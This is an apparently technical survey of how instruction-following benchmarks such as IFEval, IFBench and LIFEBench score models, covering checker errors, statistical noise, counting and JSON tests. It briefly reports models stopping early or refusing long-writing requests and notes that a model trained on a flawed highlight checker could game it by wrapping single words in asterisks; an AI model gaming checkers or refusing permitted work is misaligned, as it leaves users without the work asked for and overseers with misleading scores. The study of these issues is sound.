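*Jais 2*, by contrast, adds a rule that makes scoring stricter. A response scores zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent or excessively repetitive, however many explicit constraints it satisfies. A summary that repeats one word 300 times would therefore get no credit, but someone has to decide what counts as incoherent or excessive.

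### Removing the reasoning before scoring

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, usually between special markers, and chat products often hide this text or show it separately. If a scorer runs its checkers on everything the model wrote, a comma in the reasoning makes the response fail a ban on commas even when the answer has none. Loose scoring rarely helps, because it removes only one line from the start and the reasoning may be hundreds of lines long.

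Including a model's reasoning in the scored text can change the result far more than choosing between strict and loose scoring. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, trained Qwen3-8B with a new method and reported an IFEval score of 37.7. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) explains that the default setup for this evaluation also checks the reasoning text. It reproduced the EvoLM model, removed the reasoning before scoring, and obtained 77.6. The reproduced model may differ somewhat from the original, but other results also suggest that the scoring caused most of the gap. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, removed the reasoning from the ordinary Qwen3-8B's output and measured 73.75 percent at prompt level under strict scoring.

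Pyatkin and colleagues, Liquid AI, and Weng and colleagues all remove the reasoning before scoring. Weng and colleagues do so to score the answer that the user receives. The *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, a software library for running tests, added an option for this in July 2025. Users specify the marker that ends the reasoning and comes before the answer.

Even then, a model may reach its output length limit before it finishes reasoning. If the scorer removes the unfinished reasoning, no answer remains, and both Google Research's code and Liquid AI's scorer fail an empty response on every constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore allow reasoning models to generate more tokens than other models.

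## How often is the checker or the score wrong?

A code-checked score can be wrong because a prompt is flawed, because a checker returns the wrong result, or because of chance. Adding more prompts of the same quality reduces only the error from chance. Dong and colleagues revised 49 of IFEval's 541 prompts before building their own test on them, although only about 11 of the flaws they fixed would make an obedient model fail.

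### Flawed prompts in IFEval

Dong and colleagues found the flaws by reviewing the test and collecting reports from other users. They sorted them into four classes.

| Flaw | Example | Prompts revised |
|---|---|---|
| The checker tests something other than what the prompt asks | The prompt asks for at least five sections, and the checker requires exactly five | 37 |
| The prompt contradicts the checker's settings | The prompt asks for the letter "o" at least six times, and the setting is fewer than six | 5 |
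| Typing error | The prompt asks for exactly six asterisks and then shows seven | 1 |
| The constraints cannot hold together | The prompt asks the model to repeat a request that contains commas, and to use no commas | 6 |

One more fault was fixed in the checker's code instead of the prompt. The prompt asks for at least four "#" characters, but the checker that counts letters accepted only the letters a to z.

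Most of the 37 mismatches probably have little effect on scores. In 29 of them, the prompt asks for all capitals or all lowercase, and the checker also requires English, which the prompt doesn't mention. Models usually answer English prompts in English anyway. In four more, the prompt asks for two jokes, or two of something else, without saying that they must differ, but few models would tell the same joke twice.

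The contradictory and impossible prompts matter more. No response can satisfy the six impossible ones under strict scoring, and a model fails the five contradictory ones by doing what they say. A model that obeyed every instruction it could would therefore score about 98 percent. Current scores are close to that. GPT-5 scored 95.9 percent on the revised prompts, so it failed 22 of them. Another 11 unavoidable failures would raise that to 33.

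Loose scoring can hide an impossible prompt. Suppose a prompt contains commas and asks the model to repeat it before writing a story, but bans commas from the whole response. The model repeats the prompt on the first line, commas included, and then writes a story without commas. The full response passes the repetition check, and the version without its first line passes the comma check. The loose scorer checks each constraint separately, so the response passes both.

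*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built a newer test from IFBench's constraints. To guard against impossible combinations, it kept a task only if a strong model satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. This filter can't remove tasks where the checker passes bad responses, and it discards a sound task if the checker fails every good response.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test in which models change existing software.

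### How checkers misjudge responses

A checker can also be wrong when the prompt is sound. It gives a false negative when it fails a response that a reasonable reader would say follows the instruction, and a false positive when it passes one that a reasonable reader would say doesn't. Many of these errors come from the general-purpose language tools that checkers use.

A sentence splitter may have a list of common abbreviations, but it can still split a sentence after an unusual one. Headings and list items often have no period, so it may join a heading to the sentence below. The checker can then count five or seven sentences in a response where a reader would count six.

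A word tokenizer divides text into words. One simple rule treats every unbroken run of letters and digits as a word, so it splits "don't" in two at the apostrophe. Under that rule, a 295-word letter with ten contractions would count as 305 words and fail a 300-word limit. The same error could let a response that is too short pass a 300-word minimum. Rules like this also work poorly in languages such as Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words.

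Language identifiers are unreliable on short answers such as "No", which could be English, Spanish or Italian. Some also sample the text at random, so a checker that uses one can give different results for the same response unless the programmer fixes the random seed.

IFBench needs more external libraries than IFEval does. EvalScope's documentation lists spaCy, which splits text and labels parts of speech; syllapy, which counts syllables; and a library that recognizes emoji. An update to any of them could change whether the same response passes.

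One IFBench constraint asks for bullet points marked with asterisks, each with a sub-bullet marked with a hyphen. Xu and colleagues found that its checker fails any response with an asterisk elsewhere, such as one that uses bold type. They left this constraint out of their test. They also left out the constraint on how much a response must overlap with the prompt, because the result depends mostly on the response's length.

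A copy of the bullet checker also makes the opposite error, passing some responses that have no bullets. The copy is in *Add IFEval* (SandyYuan, 2026), which proposed adding IFBench's checkers to another software package. An automated code reviewer examined the proposed code. The checker splits the response at every asterisk and looks for a hyphen in each piece after the first. A response with no asterisks has only one piece, so the checker has nothing to search and passes it.

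The official code may differ from this copy, but a checker that works this way would also fail bold type in the way Xu and colleagues describe. If the official checker has the same fault, loose scoring would pass almost any response on this constraint, because one of the eight versions of each response it tests has no asterisks.

The reviewer flagged seven other possible faults in the copy, four of which could change a verdict. For example, one checker tests whether sentences have the same number of characters but not whether all their words differ, which the instruction also requires. Another can fail a response that has a blank line between sentences. A third uses word positions where its instruction specifies character positions, though Xu and colleagues describe both the official constraint and its checker as using character positions. These reports still need to be checked against the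 official code, since automated reviewers make mistakes and developers may have fixed some of the faults.

Two laboratories that both report "IFEval" may also be running different checkers. Inspect Evals uses a fork, or separately maintained copy, of the official program. context-bench's *IFEvalChecker*, a rewrite of the checkers, describes the all-capitals constraint as requiring each word to start with a capital. "This Is A Sentence" would pass that rule but fail the original one. Xu and colleagues note that a later checker update affected three of their tasks. A published score is therefore easier to interpret if the report gives the checker version.

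### Why small errors matter near 100 percent

Let p be the share of responses that truly comply, a the false-negative rate and b the false-positive rate. The score that the test reports is then

s = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose a checker wrongly fails 3 percent of compliant responses and wrongly passes 2 percent of noncompliant ones. The responses that pass will then be 97 percent of the compliant ones plus the 2 percent of noncompliant ones that pass by mistake.

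| True compliance | Reported score | Reported failures | Share of those failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 3% |
| 80% | 78.0% | 22.0% | 11% |
| 95% | 92.3% | 7.8% | 37% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 4.0% | 75% |

The checker has the same error rates in every row. At 50 percent compliance, its two kinds of error nearly cancel out, and almost every failure it reports is real. At 99 percent, there are few bad responses left to catch, but it still fails 3 percent of the good ones, so three of every four reported failures are mistakes. A developer who studied these failures to improve the model would mostly be looking at the checker's errors.

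Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

p = (s − b) / (1 − a − b)

To use it, someone has to read samples of both the passing and the failing responses and estimate a and b from them. Dong and colleagues' count of flawed prompts can't supply these rates, because the checker may still judge responses to a flawed prompt correctly and may misjudge responses to a sound one.

If a and b are the same for every model, the errors shrink the gaps between models slightly but don't change their ranking. But the rates can differ because models write in different styles. Suppose two models both comply 97 percent of the time, but one often uses bold type, so the checker wrongly fails 5 percent of its compliant responses and only 1 percent of the other model's. With b still at 2 percent, the models score 92.2 and 96.1. The whole 3.9-point gap comes from formatting that the prompts didn't prohibit.

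Checker errors also add up when a prompt has several constraints. If each checker wrongly fails 2 percent of the responses that meet its constraint, and the errors are independent, a response that meets all three constraints in a prompt will fail at least one check 5.9 percent of the time.

### Do checkers fail too many responses or pass too many?

The best evidence comes from training, where a checker's result serves as the reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in such rewards. They conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what the checker tests and who wrote it.

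Programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by failing correct answers, for example when the reference is "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". In one study, a rule-based checker for mathematics failed 10.4 percent of correct answers and passed no incorrect ones. At that rate, a model that solved every problem would score 89.6 percent. Another study examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5 percent were correct.

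Tests that run a model's code mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because a program can pass if no test exposes its mistake. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' scores dropped by as much as 28.9 percent. Tests can also be too strict. In one study, 61.9 percent of the replacement tests that a language model wrote rejected the correct solution.

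Checkers for constraints probably make both kinds of error, failing some responses that comply and passing some that don't. The exact-match check that fails a closing sentence because it is in bold resembles answer matching. IFEval's checker for highlighted sections resembles an incomplete test, since it can pass a response that has no sections. This is only an analogy, because most of the evidence in Gupta and Joshi's review comes from mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

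The review also found that the effect of errors on training depends less on how common they are than on whether a model can learn to cause them. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of mathematics questions, and the trained model reached 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent without the errors. In another, an arithmetic checker wrongly rewarded responses that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, versus 85.6 percent with a correct checker. A model trained with IFEval's highlight checker could learn to put single words between asterisks instead of writing sections.

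### How much does the score vary by chance?

IFEval's prompts are a small sample of all the prompts that its authors could have written. If a model passes a share p of n prompts, the standard error, a measure of how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At a score of 80 percent, the standard error is 1.7 points for IFEval's 541 prompts and 2.3 points for IFBench's 300. The range within two standard errors of the score, which covers the true value about 95 percent of the time, is 76.6 to 83.4 for IFEval and 75.4 to 84.6 for IFBench. At a score of 95 percent on IFEval, the standard error is 0.9 points, so a 3 percent false-negative rate would distort the score more than chance would.

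Researchers can compare two models more precisely than these ranges suggest, because both models answer the same prompts. Suppose one model passes 20 IFEval prompts that the other fails, and fails 8 that the other passes. It leads by 12 prompts, or 2.2 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of about 2.4 points for the difference. Using only the 28 prompts on which the models differ gives about 1.0, which makes the evidence of a real lead much stronger. Few published tables include the per-prompt verdicts needed for this calculation.

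The same model can also pass a prompt on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pyatkin and colleagues limit this variation by running IFBench at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. Liquid AI runs each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.6, which allows some randomness.

Averaging several attempts per prompt helps, but 1,500 responses to 300 prompts are less informative than responses to 1,500 different prompts. Suppose a model always passes 60 percent of prompts and passes each of the others half the time, for an average score of 80 percent. On 300 prompts, the standard error of that score is 2.3 points with one attempt per prompt and 1.6 with five. More attempts can't reduce it below 1.4, because the score still depends on which prompts are in the test.

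Gemini 2.5 Pro has an IFEval score of 65.4 on Pyatkin and colleagues' leaderboard. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the same model scored above 90 percent on 21 of IFEval's 25 constraint types and at least 74 percent on the other four. This difference is too large to be chance, and it probably comes from how someone ran the test, such as with an output limit that cut answers short.

### IFEval++ and ten versions of each prompt

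Even a correct score on one set of prompts may not show whether a model would follow the same instruction in slightly different words. Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ to test this. For each of IFEval's 541 prompts, it includes the original and nine variants that a language model wrote. Three variants reword the prompt, three add a compatible instruction that the scorer ignores, and three change the constraint's settings, or the task if the constraint has no settings.

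One variant of the prompt for a blog post about sleep asks for "a blog-style article" of at least 400 words. Another keeps the original wording and adds a request for a blank line between paragraphs. A third asks for around 450 words instead of at least 400.

To catch flawed variants, the researchers gave another model each prompt and its checkers' code. The model detected 2,997 of 3,000 prompts to which they had deliberately added errors.

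The reliable@k measure gives a group of k prompts a 1 if the model passes all of them and a 0 otherwise. The reported figure is the average over all 541 groups. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, and with k = 10 a single failure gives the whole group a 0. All verdicts use strict prompt-level scoring.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. GPT-5 did best, but its score still fell from 95.9 percent on IFEval to 78.4 percent on reliable@10, a relative decrease of 18.3 percent. The largest relative decrease was 61.8 percent, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 58.0 percent to 22.2 percent. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Google's Gemma 3 27B was 17th among the 26 open models on IFEval but seventh on reliable@10.

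Part of the decrease comes from requiring a model to pass all ten prompts in a group. A model that passed each prompt with a probability of 95.9 percent, independently of the others, would pass all ten only 65.8 percent of the time. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures were concentrated in fewer groups. A large drop therefore doesn't by itself show that small changes in wording confuse a model.

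Dong and colleagues repeated the same prompt ten times on each of four models, which gives a fairer comparison. They used a temperature of 1 for the repeats, which makes responses vary more.

| Model | Original prompt, one attempt | Original prompt, all ten attempts | Ten different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
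| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |

Changing the prompt lowered each model's score by 12 to 18 points more than repeating it, even though the repeats used a more random setting. Rewording explains only part of the difference. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4 percent of groups, compared with 86.5 percent for variants that added an instruction and 88.7 percent for variants that changed the constraint or task. Some of the changed constraints are also harder, since a model can satisfy "at least 400 words" by writing 700 but has to control its length to write "around 450".

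The drop also varied by constraint. Across six strong models, average accuracy on the rule that requires a title was 99.1 percent, and reliable@10 was 96.0. On the rule that requires all capitals, the figures were 79.7 and 38.7. Dong and colleagues suggest that models may not have learned which tokens contain lowercase letters. The checker may also contribute, because it has to identify the language of the text, and language identifiers rarely see text written entirely in capitals. Reading the failed responses would show how many contain lowercase letters.

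Requiring ten passes in a row magnifies any error in the checkers or prompts. If 2 percent of verdicts on good responses were wrong, and the errors were independent, a perfect model would fail 18.3 percent of the groups. GPT-5 failed 21.6 percent. Dong and colleagues argue that GPT-5's high score shows that most of the prompts are valid, which is reasonable, but a 2 percent error rate could still produce most of those failures. Their screening makes such a rate less likely, but it is hard to rule out because the errors they introduced on purpose may have been easier to detect than accidental ones.

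They also raised reliable@10 without training, by having a model write several responses to each prompt and using a program that checks the constraints to select one that passes. With three responses per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in the comparison. But if the selection program has the same faults as the scoring program, a response that passes by mistake will count as an improvement.

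## Do length and letter constraints measure obedience or counting?

If a user asks for a product description of exactly 200 words and gets one of 187, the checker correctly returns fail, but that result doesn't show whether the model ignored the limit or aimed for 200 words and lost count. Only ignoring the limit is disobedience. Many constraints in IFEval and IFBench leave the same doubt because they require a certain number of words, sentences, keywords or letters.

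### Why counting is hard for a language model

Before a model processes a prompt, a program splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which becomes "str", "raw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model must have learned how each token is spelled. The paper tested GPT-4o on counting the r's in each of 7,790 English words, and it often answered wrongly. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) says that models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" until recently.

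Tokens only partly explain why models fail letter constraints. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on spelling rules with 2,007 target words. Models did worse on words with more letters even when the number of tokens was the same (a partial correlation of −0.45), while the number of tokens made little difference among words of the same length (−0.11). *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that Llama, Qwen and Gemma models often represent letters well in their early layers but fail to pass that information on to later ones.

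Models also have trouble locating letters. In *CharBench* (2025), models averaged 43.6 and 32.4 percent accuracy on two tasks about the position of characters in a text. IFBench has a constraint of this kind, in which the model must return the text between two character positions.

Counting words is a different problem. A model writes one token at a time and can't revise what it has written. This process doesn't keep an exact count of words, and a single word may take several tokens. To finish at word 200, the model has to begin its last sentence at the right point, so it needs a rough estimate of how much it has written and how much is left to say.

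Models do seem to represent length roughly. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, predicted the length of a response from the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B. The state at the last token predicted it well, even in the second layer, and the state at the first token contained some information about how long the response would be. But a state that correlates with length is not an exact count. When Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, gave three models their own summaries and asked how long they were, the errors were larger for longer summaries.

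### How scores vary with the limit and the type of rule

In a pilot for IFEval++ using 10,944 prompts with word limits from 50 to 800, Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy changed sharply between neighboring limits. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many prompts fail. The swings were largest for "around", which rules out responses that are too long or too short. This suggests that losing count isn't the only problem, since that alone should make accuracy change smoothly as the limit rises.

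Any response that satisfies "at most 600" also satisfies "at most 610", so counting alone can't explain the failures at 610. The model must have written longer responses to some prompts when the limit was 610. Some of this may be chance, because each setting has only 48 prompts, which gives a standard error of 5.8 points at a score of 80 percent.

Scores also differ widely by type of constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues break down the scores of Tülu 3 DPO, an open model with eight billion parameters, before and after further training in which checkers supplied the reward.

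| Family | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable format | IFEval | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| Change of case | IFEval | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| Keywords | IFEval | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| Length | IFEval | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| Count | IFBench | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format | IFBench | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Sentence | IFBench | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| Words | IFBench | 7.0 | 48.1 |

The model scored 94.2 on IFEval's format rules and 13.3 on IFBench's sentence rules, but that gap isn't all due to counting, because IFBench's rules were also less familiar. Within IFEval, which allows a fairer comparison, the model scored about 26 points lower on length than on format. But within IFBench, it did better on counting than on format. Training then raised its score on word rules by 41 points without changing how it receives text, so a fixed limit on its abilities can't explain all of the original failures.

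The names of the constraint families are a poor guide to which constraints require counting. Xu and colleagues report averages for 14 models that were given IFBench's constraints in conversations. The models satisfied 19.7 percent of sentence constraints and 53.1 percent of format constraints. But they also satisfied 51.7 percent of ratio constraints, which require comparing two counts.

The hardest constraint in the test asks for a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.6, failed in all 369 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 of 31, which shows that a response can pass the checker.

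The story requires little counting, since alphabetical order determines the next letter, but it requires 26 correct sentences in a row. A model that got each sentence right 90 percent of the time, independently, would finish the alphabet in about 6 percent of attempts, or 24 times in 369. There were no successes, which suggests a more regular cause than occasional independent errors. A story could fail because the model wrote an introductory sentence before it, or because a sentence splitter divided one sentence in two. Only reading the failed stories would show whether the models skipped letters, added sentences or never attempted the alphabet.

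### Comparing "exactly" with "at least"

One way to separate counting from obedience is to keep the number the same and change how precisely the model has to hit it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *LIFEBench* with 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, including questions, summaries and stories. Each task appears at each of ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), once each with "equal to", "at most" and "at least". They ran the resulting 10,800 prompts on 26 models from early 2025 or before.

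The test gives partial credit. If d is the difference between the actual and requested lengths, divided by the requested length, a response that is too short scores

100 × e^(5d)

If the target is 200 words, a 190-word response (d = −0.05) scores 78 and a 100-word response scores 8. Overlong responses lose fewer points, because a user can cut extra text more easily than supply missing text. Under "at most" and "at least" constraints, every compliant response scores 100.

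Under "equal to", 23 of the 26 models averaged less than 60. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with 75.4, compared with 99.5 under "at most" and 97.0 under "at least". The averages hide a large difference between short and long texts:

| Model | Words requested | At least | At most | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 256 | 100 | 91.6 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | 8,192 | 1.9 | 100 | 1.6 |
| o3-mini | 256 | 100 | 99.9 | 79.4 |
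| o3-mini | 8,192 | 76.2 | 100 | 16.7 |

At 256 words, both models adjusted their length in the right direction but had trouble hitting the exact number, as a model that follows the instruction but counts badly would. A high score on "at least" or "at most" alone is weak evidence, because a very long response satisfies the first and a single word satisfies the second. High scores on both at the same number are more informative.

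Miscounting no longer plausibly explains why models fall short when asked for 8,192 words. Told to write at least that many, GPT-4o fell short by 83 percent on average, writing about 1,400 words. Some models may be unable to write such long texts, but others stopped early or refused. *LIFEBench* found such evasions in more than 10 percent of responses on average at this length.

The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. It fell only 12 percent short when asked for at least 8,192 words, so it could write texts of nearly that length. But it missed by 66 percent on average when asked for exactly 8,192. Neither poor counting nor a limit on output length accounts for that difference.

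Reasoning can help with short texts because the model can write a draft first. In a case study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning wrote a draft, counted its words and revised it if the number was wrong. This worked for some short limits but not for long ones. Newer reasoning models do very well on some counting tasks, such as those in COLLIE. GPT-5 scored far higher on them than GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers. Xu and colleagues found a smaller gain on their harder test. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's pass rate from 22.3 to 37.6 percent, though some of the tasks involve no counting. The model also used several times as many tokens with reasoning on.

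### Allowing a margin and changing the wording

Very short answers make it easier to keep count. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words to 100 simple requests, with each response capped at 120 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right number of words 82.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.7 percent for GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off and 24.7 percent for Mistral Small.

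Most of the misses were small. Across 11 of the models, the average error was 0.71 words. The researchers excluded two Gemini models because their saved responses were only about three words long whatever the target, possibly due to a fault in how the software saved them.

Six models also received the same requests with a range of 8 to 12 words instead of an exact number. Their average rose from 47.2 to 89.4 percent, and GPT-4o mini's score rose from 53.7 to 97.0. These models would therefore score much higher on a test that allowed a margin. The best margin depends on the instruction, since "exactly eight words" allows none but a user who writes "about 200 words" probably expects one.

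Zhan and colleagues then changed the wording but kept the number the same. The 11 models complied 49.2 percent of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 18.7 percent of the time with "Use no word count except N". Claude Opus 4.8's compliance fell from 80.7 to 24.0 percent. When asked for five words on the chemical symbol for gold, GPT-5.5 answered "Gold's chemical symbol is Au." to the first wording and "Au" to the second.

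A five-word answer requires the same counting under either wording, so counting can't explain the drop. Some people may also find "Use no word count except N" unclear. In 90 percent of their judgments, five annotators took it to require exactly N words. They unanimously read "Your answer should have no length other than N words" that way, yet the models complied only 36.9 percent of the time. A length score can therefore also depend on whether the model understands the sentence that states the limit.

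Besides negative wording, the position of the number can reduce compliance. In a comparison of nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive instruction ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N") reduced compliance from 54.9 to 36.7 percent.

### Testing counting by itself

Researchers can also give a model a finished text and ask how long it is, ideally in a separate prompt that doesn't mention a target length. In *LIFEBench*, models had to state the word count at the end of each response, and the stated counts were closer to the requested length than the actual counts were. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the requested number even when its response had a different length, and such a count is weak evidence of whether the model can count.

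Using separate prompts, Xiao and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models that estimated length more accurately also controlled it better. This could mean only that stronger models are better at both. *LARFT* gives more direct evidence from an experiment in which learning to count helped only after models were also trained to act on the count. Four small models were first trained only to count the words in a text, and their LIFEBench scores barely changed, from 40.9 to 40.7 for one and from 46.0 to 46.8 for another. When the same models were then rewarded for writing the requested length, they scored 3.93 points higher on average than models trained with the reward alone.

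A tool can remove most of a model's need to count. Xiao and colleagues paused Qwen3-8B at the end of each sentence, inserted the number of words written so far, and let it continue. They measured how often it came within 10 words of a target between 100 and 400 words, and how often it wrote exactly the requested number of sentences.

| Task and target | Without counter | With counter |
|---|---|---|
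| Summaries of government reports, words | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Summaries of government reports, sentences | 35.6% | 79.5% |
| Biographies, words | 8.6% | 73.7% |
| Biographies, sentences | 26.4% | 97.9% |

A model judge rated the text about as highly as before. The gains suggest that most of the original failures came from losing count, since the model used the count well once it had it. Even with the counter, about half of the summaries missed their word target by more than 10 words. These misses don't necessarily mean that the model ignored the limit, because the count appears only between sentences, and one long sentence can take a text from too short to too long.

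*Plan-and-Write* (2025) gets some of this benefit without a tool by prompting the model to count words as it writes and then put the text into its final form. Responses came closer to the requested length than with an ordinary prompt, so a plain length score can underestimate what a model can do.

### When the reason for a failure matters

Someone who needs 200 words has little reason to care whether a model miscounted or ignored the limit. If a web form cuts off text after 200 words, a 213-word response loses its ending either way. On this view, counting is part of following the instruction, just as knowing French is part of following an instruction to answer in French. A score that excused every lack of ability would also reward a model that attempted every constraint and met none of them.

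This is a good argument for publishing the plain pass rate, so that users know how often the model will do what the prompt asks. The rate should be measured with the setup users will have, including any reasoning or counting tool.

The pass rate is less useful for predicting how a model will treat other instructions. A model that misses a 200-word target by three words may still reliably leave out a customer's name when told to, because that takes no counting. A model can therefore rank low on a benchmark with many counting rules while obeying most of what people ask. Comparing scores on "exactly" and "at least" constraints, or scores with and without a counting tool, gives better evidence of whether a model follows the instructions it is able to follow.

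Developers need to know why a model fails a constraint because the remedies differ. A counter helps a model that loses count, and a clearer prompt helps one that misreads the limit, but neither will do much for one that stops after 1,400 words when asked for 8,192. Test results would be more useful if they showed how far above or below the target each response was, as well as whether it passed.

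## How is JSON and other structured output tested?

When a program reads a model's response, a small mistake in its form can stop the program from working. Developers therefore often ask for JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format that stores data in named fields. Suppose Ana Ruiz emails a restaurant to ask for a table for four. A model could turn her email into this JSON object:

`{"name": "Ana Ruiz", "guests": 4}`

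The restaurant's software also needs to know which fields to expect and what they may contain. A JSON Schema, which is also JSON text, lays this down:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "name": {"type": "string"},
    "guests": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}
  },
  "required": ["name", "guests"]
}
```

Under this schema, a booking must have a name, which is text, and a guest count, which is a whole number of at least 1.

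### Four levels of success

A response parses if a JSON parser can read it. Tests can also check whether it fits the schema, has correct values, and contains nothing but the JSON. A response can pass some of these checks and fail others.

| Response | Parses | Fits the schema | Values correct | Nothing around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `{"name": "Ana Ruiz", "guests": 4}` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
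| `{"name": "Ana Ruiz", "guests": 5}` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| `{"name": "Ana Ruiz", "guests": "four"}` | Yes | No | Only to a reader | Yes |
| `{"name": "Ana Ruiz", "guests": 4` | No | No | Only to a reader | Yes |
| `Here it is: {"name": "Ana Ruiz", "guests": 4}` | Only once extracted | Only once extracted | Yes | No |

The booking for five does the most harm, because the software would accept it and reserve the wrong table.

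The result for the last response depends on whether the scorer extracts the JSON before parsing it. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a test of small models that write instructions for software tools, reports results with and without extraction. Its parser deletes code fences (the lines of three backticks that mark a block of code in markdown), then keeps everything from the first opening brace to the last closing one. A separate check parses the whole response without these steps.

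IFEval's JSON constraint reads "Entire output should be wrapped in JSON format". According to systems-analysis.ru's *IFEval Benchmark*, the checker requires the complete response to parse. It therefore rejects invalid JSON and any text around the JSON, but doesn't compare the output with a schema or correct values. For example, one IFEval prompt asks for an advertisement for a comfortable diaper, all in JSON. An empty object, `{}`, would pass, and the whole advertisement on one line between double quotation marks would too, because a quoted string is valid JSON by itself.

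### Why responses break a schema

Many developers put the schema in the prompt, check each response, and ask again if it fails. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested this method on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each model answered questions in three steps, each with its own schema, and the prompt asked for JSON only. Every response was checked with Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against rules. A model that failed received the error message and up to three more attempts.

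Failure rates ranged from 3.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku put a code fence around each of its 475 first attempts. Developers commonly try to prevent this with instructions that ban code fences and introductory remarks, such as *JSON_FORMAT_INSTRUCTIONS*, a standard prompt in the popular software library LangChain.

Deleting the fences would have fixed only 45 percent of Haiku's 640 fenced responses, compared with 90 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's 41. Most of the rest also had a text field over its character limit. The parser stopped at the fence and reported only invalid JSON, so the model got no error about the length. In 24 cases Haiku used up all four attempts with the same field too long each time.

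Models with similar failure rates can need different remedies. GPT-4o failed in 16.0 percent of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 15.7 percent, but GPT-4o mostly failed by returning the schema itself instead of an object that fits it, while Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed by writing too much. When Verma raised three length limits from 250 or 400 characters to between 800 and 1,200 and rechecked the same 178 Sonnet responses, failures fell from 28 to 10. A pass rate therefore depends partly on whether the schema's limits are sensible.

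### From checking keys to checking values

A test can cover more formats than JSON. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *StructEval*, used 2,035 examples in 18 formats, including YAML, CSV and HTML. Some ask the model to write a file from a description, and others ask it to convert one format to another. For text formats, the score is

s = 0.2 × syntax + 0.8 × keys

where syntax is 1 if the output parses and 0 otherwise, and keys is the share of required items that a program finds in it.

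One example prompt requires a description of a fictional scientific article, with a title, exactly two authors, a whole number for the year and a list of keywords. The program checks for five items, including the second author's affiliation and the third keyword. A response with three authors and the year "unknown" could get full marks, because the program checks that the year field is present but not its type. A response with only two keywords would score 0.84, although the prompt doesn't require a third.

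For formats that produce a picture or web page, StructEval's software displays the result and GPT-4.1-mini answers questions about it. The model's answers count for 70 percent of the score, so this part of the test relies on a model judge. OpenAI's o1-mini had the best overall score in 2025, at 75.58. All the models scored above 95 on some tasks, such as writing markdown, and below 50 on others, such as writing diagrams in the Mermaid language. Much stronger models have since replaced all of them.

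Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, also test whether the values are right. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema. The sources were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 meetings, all already converted to text so that a model's ability to read images or understand speech wouldn't affect the result. Their main measure is

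value accuracy = values that match the answer key / values in the answer key

A response that breaks the schema scores zero. These were some of the results on the Wikipedia passages, in percent:

| Model | Fits the schema | Value accuracy | Whole object correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2 | 83.0 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 48.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4 | 80.9 | 45.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8 | 69.3 | 37.6 |

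GPT-5.4's output almost always fitted the schema, but fewer than half of its objects were entirely correct. The highest value accuracy was 67.2 percent on scanned documents and 23.7 percent on meetings. In one meeting, the participants set a product's target market at "15 to 35 years" and a model returned "25 to 35", an error that a program can't catch if it checks only the schema.

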